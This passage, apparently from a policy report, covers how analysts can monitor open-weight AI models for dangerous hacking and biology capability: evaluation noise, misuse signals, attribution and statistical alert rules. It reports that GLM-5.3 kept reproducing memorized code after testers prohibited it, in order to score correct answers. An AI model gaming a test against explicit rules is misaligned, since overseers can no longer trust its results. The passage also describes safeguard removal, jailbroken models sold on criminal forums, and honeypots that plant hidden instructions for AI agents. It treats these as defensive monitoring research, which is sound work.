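The GLM-5.2 column shows how much scores vary when the model stays the same. CAISI gave its score a standard error of 0.9 points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 19.6% to 23.2%, just below the joint assessment's 24%. Across all five results, the standard deviation is about 2.8 points, three times CAISI's standard error, because testers use different software and settings. If two testers each test a different model, a difference of less than about eight points could easily come from their methods.

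GLM-5.3's improvement is far larger than that, and the two models came out only two months apart. Its lowest score, excluding the failed run with Japan's original settings, is almost 28 percentage points above GLM-5.2's highest. Going from 21.0% to 52.1% raises the odds of success about fourfold, which would be worth roughly 245 points on CAISI's scale if all the steps in the test were equally difficult.

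The number of complete attacks also suggests that GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level, a complete attack, on eight of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 reached it on none. If the two models were equally capable, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of all eight favoring the same one would be 1 in 128.

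GLM-5.3's standing against the best closed models is less clear. Anthropic's analysis counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, as Blanco also reports. If both models made 410 attempts, the success rates and their 95% confidence intervals are:

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2% | 9.4% to 15.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.7% | 10.7% to 17.3% |

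The difference is 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) = 0.023

or 2.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.1 points in GLM-5.3's favor to 6.1 points in Mythos Preview's. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. The result is therefore within the noise, but it doesn't show that the models are equal, since Mythos Preview could still be several points better.

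These intervals also assume that the attempts are independent. If testers try the same 41 tasks ten times each, they learn less than they would from 410 different tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, 410 attempts give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the margin of error for GLM-5.3's score grows from about 3 points to 7. The best remedy is to add new tasks instead of repeating old ones.

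On a second test, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts each, GLM-5.3 would have four successes and GLM-5.2 none, and equally good models would differ by that much about one time in eight. With 400 attempts each, the difference would be 16 successes, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Low scores like these can give the earliest sign of a new capability, so testers should publish the counts behind them.

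Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and Japan's institute, which don't sell models, also found the jump. Z.ai's own figures are consistent with it, although they put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, while the two did almost equally well at finding flaws.

ExploitBench is limited because it runs V8 by itself, without a real browser's other protections, and uses flaws that are already public. An October report listed by Epoch AI provides evidence closer to real use. It found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

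### When a model reaches the answer by cheating

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 support the finding of a jump but also show that a score can mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model gained access to internal services, moved between machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. With only 13 scenarios, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 50%. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

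In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source software. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can find an inserted flaw by looking for what has changed, without understanding why it is dangerous. The test did not prohibit reproducing memorized code, but when Irregular explicitly prohibited it in further tests, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

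Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new software for the test and keeping it private. They should also read a sample of the successful runs, since a count of correct answers doesn't show how the model found them.

Memorization matters a great deal when a test is meant to show whether a model can find new flaws. It matters less for attacks on systems that nobody has updated, because an attack the model partly remembers can still break into them. An alert should therefore state which of these abilities the test measured.

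### When a test makes a model look too weak

A test can also fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. In Japan's first result for GLM-5.3, for example, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, below its predecessor. When the institute examined the records, it found that the model had never called the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack it had built on those tasks earned no points.

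The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the software passed earlier reasoning back to the model at each new step, and the score rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute couldn't say how much each change contributed because it made all three at once. A monitor that had accepted the first score would have missed the largest recent jump in an open model's hacking skill.

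Three inexpensive checks would have caught the error. Analysts can count how often a model submits an answer, investigate any new model that scores below its predecessor, and try to reproduce one of the developer's published results. CAISI used the third check for GLM-5.2. It also found that leaving out a prompt Z.ai recommended lowered the model's math scores by 5% to 10%.

A larger token budget can change the results just as much. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks when it had ten million. Better tools help too. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS reports that GLM-5.2 reproduced 93.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test when it worked inside the company's own attack-and-defense system, compared with the 77.2% that Z.ai had reported. NSFOCUS was advertising its product, but attackers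 can also build tools around a model.

Analysts should therefore treat a capability score as a minimum. They should report the token budget and tools with every score, and avoid calling a model incapable just because it failed one test.

Safeguards can also make a score too low. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. It tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size. This makes sense because a small model has little dangerous knowledge for its refusals to hold back. For example, if refusals block 90% of useful answers, a model that could score 20% without them scores 2%, a gap of 18 points, while a model that could score 80% scores 8%, a gap of 72 points.

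Those models are several generations old, so the gap may be different today. It also varies by subject. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but never refused to build attacks in ExploitBench, so removing its safeguards would probably change its ExploitBench score very little. Its score on a biological test could change more. CAISI did not test any models with their built-in refusals removed. A monitor's operators should test an altered copy of each listed model as well as the original, to measure what an attacker could use.

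### Fine-tunes that add capability

GLM-5.3 also shows how much further training can add. According to Xu, in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its gains came from extensive additional training. In the corrected Japanese test, its ExploitBench score was two and a half times GLM-5.2's. A weight fingerprint might show that two such models are related, but it wouldn't show the difference in skill.

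Analysts should give specialized fine-tunes a short capability test and run the base model on the same test with the same settings. They shouldn't compare a fine-tune's score with an old published figure for its base model, because a difference in settings alone could produce an apparent jump.

Testing many fine-tunes also produces false alarms. Suppose 200 of them are no better than their base model, which completes 20% of tasks, and each attempts 41 tasks once. The best of the 200 would typically score between 35% and 40% by luck, almost twice its true success rate. Analysts can check for this by retesting the top ten on different tasks. A lucky model will usually fall back toward 20%, while one that has truly improved will keep most of its lead over the base model.

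### Biological models need separate tests

Biological AI tools don't appear in general chatbot rankings, so analysts who follow only those rankings will miss jumps in what the tools can do. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled a risk index of such tools, which a monitor could use as a starting list.

These tools also do different jobs, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new sequences, so analysts need a separate trend for each type. Biologists have to decide which improvements would matter to an attacker. A better score on a computer benchmark doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory. Testing dangerous designs there would be hazardous, so evaluators may have to rely on harmless substitutes, such as ordinary proteins with a similar structure.

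Developers can leave hazardous sequences out of a biological model's training data, but someone else might add them later through fine-tuning. A monitor should therefore check the data used to train new versions of the most capable tools. It should also consider language models that can operate these tools, since they might let someone with little training use software that once required a specialist.

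In CAISI's biological tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore describe the model's safeguards and can't show whether its biological skill had jumped.

### When to test again

Capability results can go out of date before anyone publishes them. On October 2, 2026, Japan's institute reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread only to a limited extent among open models. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 was already available. Four weeks later, the institute published results that suggested the opposite. A monitor should retest when something relevant changes instead of waiting for an annual review.

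| Trigger | What to do | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new open model comes near the top of a general index | Run the full set of tests | One week |
| A developer releases a more heavily trained version of a listed model | Test it as a new model | One week |
| A closed model makes a jump | Retest the best open models on the same task and add harder tasks | Two weeks |
| A new model scores below its predecessor or rarely submits answers | Check the settings and run the test again | Before publishing any result |
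| Two testers' scores for the same model differ by more than eight points | Compare their settings and rerun the test with both | Two weeks |
| A fine-tune clearly outperforms its base model in a hazardous field | Retest both on new tasks | Three days |
| New software or a larger token budget greatly improves one model | Retest older listed models in the same way | One month |
| Leading models complete more than 80% of a test | Replace it with a harder one | Before the next major release |
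| A biological tool gains new training data or a major update | Ask specialists to reassess it | Two weeks |
| Nothing on this list has happened for three months | Retest the most dangerous listed models with the best current tools | Every quarter |

The deadlines are starting points for a small team. If several triggers occur at once, analysts should start with the model whose weights are already public and whose possible jump in capability would give defenders the least time to prepare.

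## Following models into use and misuse

A dangerous model does no harm until someone runs it, so analysts who have found and tested one also need to know whether people are using it and what for. They can rarely observe this directly. The table lists eight indirect signs, starting with those furthest from harm.

| Sign | Typical delay | Main bias | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from a hub | A day to a week | Automatic programs inflate the count; private copying adds nothing | Which models are attracting attention |
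| Repackaging | Hours to days | A few publishers produce most copies | Whether people with cheaper computers can run the model |
| Listing in a registry such as Ollama's | Days to weeks | Favors small, popular models | How easily a beginner can install the model |
| Application code | Weeks to months | Leaves out private code; many projects have no users | What developers want the model for |
| Model servers exposed to the internet | Days to weeks | Finds careless owners and misses careful ones | A minimum number of computers holding the model |
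| Criminal forums | Days to weeks | Sellers boast and cheat | Which models attackers are considering |
| Decoy systems | Minutes to record a visit, weeks to interpret it | Attracts attackers who aren't choosy about targets | Whether automated attacks are under way |
| Incident and threat reports | One month to several | Covers only victims who notice and report | Real harm, but seldom the model behind it |

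The delays are rough estimates. The evidence of harm in the lower rows is generally better but takes longer to arrive, so analysts need the upper rows to notice a model early and the lower rows to find out whether it led to harm.

### What download counts distort

*Economies of Open Intelligence* provides the fullest download history, based on Hugging Face's internal records. The data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They include at most one download per user per day and exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

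Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had an implausibly large share of downloads. Much of the traffic came from software that fetches old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M in its automatic tests. To reduce this effect, the researchers also calculated figures that counted only downloads of models less than a year old at the time.

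Download counts can also understate use. A criminal who downloads a model once, copies it to ten machines and runs it all year adds one download to the count, while a company server that fetches the same model every morning adds 365.

The 200-download cutoff makes sense for a study of market share but not for early warning. It removed more than half of Hugging Face's 1.88 million models because the removed models accounted for only 2.4% of downloads. A newly altered copy of a dangerous model would start out in that group. Outsiders also can't apply the one-per-user rule, because Hugging Face's public figures are less precise than its internal ones. A monitor's operators could ask Hugging Face for cleaned download counts for only the models on their watchlist.

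Analysts also need to add up the downloads of every copy in a case. Three organizations that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Suppose an altered model has 3,000 downloads and its 12 compressed copies have 40,000 in total. An analyst who looked only at the altered model's own repository would miss 93% of the downloads. The combined figure would still overstate the number of users, since some people would try several copies.

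Total downloads for a whole model hub provide almost no information about danger. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the leading open models.

### Repackaging and removal

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed repackagings for each original safeguard-removed model on Hugging Face. Other people made about 1,800 repackagings of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two.

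Most derivative models have no derivatives of their own. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) mapped 685,000 models with declared family links and found only about 29,000 with both a parent and a descendant. If several people repackage an altered model within a week, it has probably attracted unusual interest.

Who repackages a model also matters. Three publishers produced 52% of the repackagings that 10a Labs found. One takes requests on a public page with roughly 3,000 discussions, where analysts could see demand for a model before the compressed files appear. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so a copy from that account is weak evidence of demand for that model.

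10a Labs argues that this copying makes altered models hard to remove, because taking down the original leaves copies in other accounts, formats and registries. But concentration also helps the hub. When one of the three accounts disappeared, all its repackagings went with it. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report a second search to show how many.

Attack software provides better evidence that copies can outlast a removal. ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to automate most stages of a cyberattack. Its developer removed it from GitHub in October 2026 after attackers misused it. The FBI found that it kept spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control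 panels exposed to the internet between June 1 and November 24, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to security researchers, and the publicity may have attracted new users, but people could clearly still get the software.

Analysts could run a similar check on models by searching for a removed file's hash and weight fingerprint after a day, a week and a month.

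### Applications grow where installation is easy

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on models without safeguards. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to such a model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity and document-processing tools made up 16% each.

A language model classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or producing malware. In the UFinder study, the share was 6% (14 of 229). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. 10a Labs also counted applications as malicious if their content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and it classed all the others as ambiguous, with no category for harmless ones. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

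It also doesn't show how many people use the applications. GitHub users can give a star to a project they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. A group of 109 applications had more than a third of the stars, so most of the rest probably have few users. An analyst could start with the malicious applications that have the most stars and copies.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth started to speed up in mid-2025, before the surge in altered models, so that surge can't have started it. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a new automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward.

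10a Labs instead points to easier installation through Ollama, whose registry was maturing at the time. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of altered models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry lists it and anyone can install it with one command.

The timing fits this explanation, but AI coding tools also improved during 2025, which could have increased the number of new applications of every kind. Researchers could test this by counting applications built on ordinary models over the same period. If easy installation is the main cause, the arrival of a dangerous altered model in an easy-to-use registry should worry analysts more than another ten uploads to Hugging Face.

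Download counts also exclude people who use an altered model through someone else's service. 10a Labs found 110 projects that refer to the messaging app Telegram, where an automated account can pass users' requests to a model.

### Scans of exposed model servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Researchers can find these servers by scanning internet addresses, and can often see which models are on them. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 36% appeared only once, while a stable group of 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings.

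A scan is better evidence of use than a download count because it finds models that people have installed and, in some cases, are running. Most of these models are modest, though. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and the top three families were the widely used Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. An exposed server running a model as strong as GLM-5.3 would stand out.

The researchers found at least 201 servers with a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because they could read only the instructions that servers exposed. But these servers may hold unaltered models, so analysts looking for a particular altered copy should instead compare the model names and any file hashes from a scan with the monitor's records.

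The owner of an exposed server may be a victim, because strangers can use the model for free. 48% of the servers also advertised the ability to operate other software, so someone could run a spam campaign on a home computer without the owner's knowledge. The researchers couldn't determine the network type for up to 19% of the servers, which makes it hard to find and warn the owners.

Counts of exposed servers vary even more than counts of altered models. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a search in April 2026 found more than 25,000 Ollama servers, up from 1,139 in the same search the previous September. Part of the increase probably came from improvements to Shodan, the search engine used for both counts. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated roughly 300,000 in May. The SentinelLABS total includes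 every server that appeared over almost ten months, while a single search captures far fewer. To measure a trend, one team needs to repeat the same scan and adjust for changes in its tools.

### Forums and decoys

Criminal forums can reveal interest in a model well before any attack becomes public. A security consultant told Axios that by late June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

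Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and a model advertised as secret and "custom" may turn out to be an ordinary one. Forum talk is therefore a good reason to test a model sooner but not enough to establish misuse. The evidence is stronger if several unconnected sellers name the same model, or if a buyer posts output that analysts can reproduce with it.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer that researchers set up to look vulnerable so that they can record what attackers do. To identify attackers that use language models, researchers can hide a harmless instruction in the decoy's replies. A simple attack program will ignore it, but an AI agent may follow it. Response times are a second clue, because an agent usually answers faster than a person could type.

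Suppose decoys record a million visits and 20 visitors follow the hidden instruction. If the researchers' own tests show that only half of AI agents follow it, a better estimate is 40 agents. Researchers would need to repeat those tests as agents get better at ignoring such traps. They can also set up a fake model server and record what strangers ask it to do, to learn how people exploit exposed servers.

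Decoys mostly attract attackers who try every computer they can find, so decoys provide little information about attackers who target a particular hospital. They can show that automated attacks are increasing, but they rarely reveal which model an attacker used.

### The dispute over real-world harm

Reports of actual attacks are the most direct evidence of harm but usually the slowest to arrive. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on November 13, 2026, although malicious use had begun in August. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the Commission detected an attack on October 22 and confirmed it publicly four weeks later. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days.

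GLM-5.3 has become the main test of whether open models cause serious harm. Fasano and colleagues warned about it based on laboratory tests, while Lambert looked for real-world damage and initially found little. Lambert (2026) then reconsidered that judgment in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Over the same months, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was watching for a rise in attacks. Martin (2026) covered its warnings in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

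| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Martin | Software makers were issuing record numbers of patches, with no comparable rise in attacks | Reporting on official warnings |
| September 29 | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to attackers | Laboratory tests |
| October 6 | Lambert | Little public evidence that much had changed, six weeks after the release of the weights | Public reports |
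| October 30 | Lambert | Largely the same view, but "I'm nervous about it" | A surge in serious software flaws and reported hacks |
| November 3 | NCSC, in Martin | Experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with newly found flaws, but an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect | Officials' observations |
| November 24 | NCSC, in Martin | AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September | Reports from organizations in several sectors |

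These findings are mostly compatible. Lambert expected models this capable to lead to more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than through a sudden leap in danger. The NCSC similarly described attackers who were working faster and more cheaply but exploiting only existing weaknesses. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* that the agency's annual review found 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

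The remaining disagreement is about how much damage the additional attacks will do. In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, and later acknowledged that "fine" needed a clearer definition. A monitor's operators could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what counts as serious harm, such as an attack that closes a hospital's emergency department for a day.

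The NCSC's two November statements suggest that evidence can accumulate slowly. On November 3, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly found flaws, but three weeks later the agency dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may describe different things, since attackers could switch to AI without exploiting more flaws in total. If they describe the same thing, the rise took about two months to become visible, and Lambert's first judgment came too early to reflect it.

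A lack of early reports naming a model is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. Suppose attackers used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks during the first six weeks, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly naming the model in each case within that time. The chance that they would name it in none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they had a 25% chance in each case, the figure would fall to 0.3%, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence against so many attacks.

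It is unclear whether open models caused the November rise. The NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking programs combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to models running on other companies' computers. It didn't say how much each contributed. GLM-5.3, ARTEX and a wave of newly discovered software flaws also arrived within a few months, so the timing doesn't identify the cause either.

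Coincidences can easily mislead people. The FBI published its ARTEX alert while a series of outages was hitting Microsoft, American banks and air travel, but Stanton reports that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX.

### What it takes to name the model

Connecting an attack to a particular model requires several kinds of evidence, which different organizations usually hold.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who is likely to have it |
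|---|---|---|
| An AI agent took part | Speed and patterns of activity that people or simple programs don't produce | The victim's security team |
| The attacker used a particular hacking program | Traces specific to that program | The victim or a government cyber agency |
| The program used a particular model | Settings or request records from the attacker's system | Police or a hosting company |
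| The model was a specific altered copy | The model file's hash or weight fingerprint | Police who have seized the attacker's computer |
| The model made a difference | A controlled repetition of the attack with other models | Government evaluators |

Public reports rarely give details beyond the second row. The FBI released 102 internet addresses and a set of technical fingerprints for ARTEX, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Defenders can use these to recognize the program, but Greig notes that ARTEX can work with any large language model. Investigators reportedly identified ARTEX in the European Commission case, but public accounts did not name a model.

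A cyberattack victim's records usually show only the commands that reached its network. Those commands may not identify the model behind them, because two copies of the same base model can issue nearly identical commands, as can a model trained on another's answers. An attacker can also switch models partway through. Investigators therefore need evidence from the attacker's systems, such as a settings file that names the model. Because anyone can rename an altered copy, investigators should also record the model file's hash before they shut down or wipe the machine.

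If the attacker rented access to a model, the evidence is on the hosting company's computers. The company can match the times of requests to the times of commands on the victim's network if it has kept its logs. Some hosts don't keep logs, and investigators may need a court order in another country to get them from hosts that do.

To find out whether the model made a difference to the attack, evaluators would have to repeat it on an isolated replica of the victim's network. They could test the altered model, the original model and an older open model, each with the same hacking program and budget. If the older model succeeded just as often, the newer release probably added little to this attack. If the original model refused and only the altered one succeeded, removing the safeguards made the difference, although a skilled attacker might have found another way around the refusals.

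A few well-documented cases can't show how common open models are among attackers. Suppose investigators recover the attacker's computer in ten cases and find an open model on six. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, the true share of attackers with an open model could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The sample would probably not be random, because police are more likely to catch careless attackers, and someone who runs a model locally leaves different evidence from someone who rents one.

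Agencies could collect better data by adding three questions to their incident forms: which hacking program the attacker used, which model it called, and whether anyone has the file's hash. Most victims would answer "unknown" to the last two, but the share of unknown answers would at least show how much weight to give a month when victims name no model.

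## Turning signals into graded alerts

Monitoring open models produces both counts, such as the daily number of new models with safeguards removed, and single finds, such as an altered copy of a very capable model or a seller's claim on a criminal forum. Before acting on this evidence, analysts need a statistical rule to distinguish a real rise in a count from ordinary variation, and they need to judge how credible each single find is.

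### Comparing today with the recent past

Health agencies run automatic alarm rules on thousands of disease counts every day. The rules also work on messier data. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied several of them to daily counts of online news reports, which are more like uploads to a model hub than hospital records are.

The simplest rules come from the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the American CDC. The version called C1 compares today's count, y, with the mean, ȳ, and the standard deviation, s, of the previous seven days:

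C1 = (y − ȳ) / s

Agencies usually raise an alarm when C1 exceeds 3. Suppose a hub gains 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 2 and 2 altered models over seven days. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.8, so nine models the next day would cause an alarm and eight would not. If the hub then gains eight models every day, the rule never raises an alarm, because the first day's count of eight enters the baseline and raises the threshold to about 11.

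*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows a related problem in German data. After a salmonella outbreak in 2011, the threshold was so high that the C1 detection algorithm would have missed a smaller outbreak.

The Farrington method, which many European health institutes use, looks much further back. It fits a model to several years of counts to predict the expected count, μ, in week t:

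log μ = α + βt + seasonal adjustment

It then calculates an upper limit, U, for ordinary variation and scores the actual count:

score = (y − μ) / (U − μ)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the model predicts 21 uploads with an upper limit of 35, 42 uploads score (42 − 21) / (35 − 21) = 1.5. The method gives past outbreaks less weight, and an improved version leaves out the latest 26 weeks so that a recent rise isn't treated as normal.

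*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested these rules on simulated English health data. The last column of the table converts the paper's specificity figures into days per year.

| Rule | Baseline | Alarm | Specificity | Days with a false alarm per year, for one count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Previous seven days | C1 above 3 | 92.2% | 28 |
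| C2 | Seven days, ending three days ago | C2 above 3 | 83.4% | 61 |
| C3 | Same as C2 | The amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on the last three days add up to more than 2 | 81.2% | 69 |
| Farrington, improved | Several years | Score of 1 or more | 98.1% | 7 |

The Farrington method raised the fewest false alarms but was the most likely to miss the smallest outbreaks. It needs years of past data, which a new hub monitor won't have.

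### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule can detect a rise that is too small to stand out on any one day but persists. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, build on it to detect bursts of gamma rays from space. They prove that, with a suitable setting, it finds every burst that a fixed time window would find. The rule keeps a running total, S, which it updates each day with the new count, x:

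S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

The reference value, k, depends on the normal daily rate, λ₀, and on the higher rate that analysts want to detect, λ₁:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a normal rate of 3 and a target of 6, k is 3 / 0.693 = 4.33. Counts above 4.33 raise the total, and counts below that lower it toward zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

Data from 10a Labs let us try the rule on a real event, the arrival of the automated removal tool in November 2025. The earlier rate was about 89 new originals a month, or roughly three a day. In November, people used the tool to make 132 originals, 55.5% of that month's output, so the month's total was about 238, or 7.9 a day.

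With a threshold of 10 and output spread evenly over the month, the total grows by 3.6 a day and reaches 10.8 on the third day, triggering the alarm. With ordinary random variation, the alarm would usually come between the second day and the fifth. If the tool arrived in mid-month and all 132 models followed within 15 days, output would have been about 12 a day, and the alarm would have come on the second day. 10a Labs published its figures ten months later.

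The alarm would have shown only that output had risen. Analysts would have had to read the new models' descriptions to find the cause.

A threshold of 10 is fairly strict. If uploads arrive independently at three a day, it should produce fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring medical prediction models, tested different thresholds in 48 runs. Doubling the CUSUM threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detections only from 41 to 38, but it roughly doubled the average delay.

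Analysts can choose a threshold by running the rule on data from quiet periods. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) adjusts the threshold until false alarms come at a tolerable rate, such as one a week. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) also describes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a set period. Salmon and colleagues chose a threshold for salmonella monitoring that kept this chance below 10% over a year.

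### When the count rises but the danger does not

The figure of 1,000 days assumes that uploads arrive independently, and they don't. In the 10a Labs survey, 22 producers made 31% of the originals, while 61% of producers made only one. If uploads still averaged three a day but always came in batches of three, the same rule would raise a false alarm every two or three months. One person publishing 15 models in an evening would trigger the alarm immediately, since 15 − 4.33 is more than 10.

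Counting producers instead of models reduces this problem. The survey found roughly 640 producers before the tool appeared and more than 1,055 four and a half months later. New producers had been arriving at about 29 a month, then at about 92. A count of new producers would also have shown the November change, and no single account could have caused that increase. Bulk uploads of compressed copies won't set off the rule if analysts count each case only once.

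A slowly rising baseline causes a different kind of false alarm. If the normal rate rises from three uploads a day to four as the hub grows, the rule will again go off every few months. Analysts can update the baseline on a fixed schedule, leaving out data from the most recent weeks.

After a lasting jump, analysts have to reset the rule's normal rate. Output averaged about 11 originals a day after the tool appeared, so a rule still set to three would signal an alarm constantly. But the reset makes the rule less sensitive. With a normal rate of 11 and a target of 22, the reference value is 15.9, and a further rise of five a day, as large as November's, would barely move the total. Analysts should therefore keep a separate count for each dangerous base model, because the normal rate for each is low enough that a small rise still shows.

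Reported cases can also rise only because people are looking more closely. During a severe *E. coli* outbreak in Germany in 2011, reported infections with campylobacter, another gut bacterium, went up too. Salmon and colleagues attribute this to increased awareness and testing, and note that Germany recorded only positive tests, so nobody could adjust for the number of tests. A hub monitor should record how many uploads its analysts examined each day and how many turned out to be real cases.

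### Finds that need no count

Counting rules react too late to the most dangerous events. The first altered copy of a new and very capable model adds one to the day's count, and since 1 − 4.33 is negative, the CUSUM total stays at zero. By the time ten more copies appear, anyone who wants the model could already have downloaded it.

For base models at the top of the watchlist, a single credible find should therefore start a review, regardless of the counts. A review takes an analyst only an hour or two, but a warning to hospitals requires better evidence.

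Intelligence services usually judge single reports with a two-part grade known as the Admiralty code. NATO's intelligence manual, *AJP-2*, gives a letter to the source and a number to the information. The examples in the table below apply its scales to model hubs.

| Source | Example | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | A hub's own record of when files became public | 1: confirmed by other sources | Two laboratories tested the same files separately |
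| B: usually reliable | A researcher whose past reports proved correct | 2: probably true | The weight fingerprint fits the claim |
| C: fairly reliable | A news site that sometimes misreads technical claims | 3: possibly true | The claim is plausible, but nobody has checked it |
| D: not usually reliable | A seller who has exaggerated before | 4: doubtful | The files seem too small for the model described |
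| E: unreliable | An account with a record of invented claims | 5: improbable | The file hashes match the unaltered original |
| F: cannot be judged | A first-time anonymous tipster | 6: cannot be judged | The files vanished before anyone saw them |

NATO tells analysts to judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its report, because a source's track record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Suppose an anonymous tipster sends a link to an altered model, and two laboratories confirm that it answers requests the original refuses. The report is an F1, and it deserves more attention than a B3 from a respected company that offers no evidence. Analysts also need to ask whether the source could have known what it reported, since someone who has run the model knows more about it than someone who has only read its description.

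An F6 rating means only that nobody can yet judge the source's reliability or the information's accuracy. An F6 report about one of the most dangerous base models should go to an analyst the same day, although it isn't enough to justify a warning.

### Copied reports are not corroboration

A claim becomes more believable when independent sources support it, but copies of one report can easily look like several sources. NATO uses the term circular reporting for cases where many agencies pass on a single report and someone receives it from all of them.

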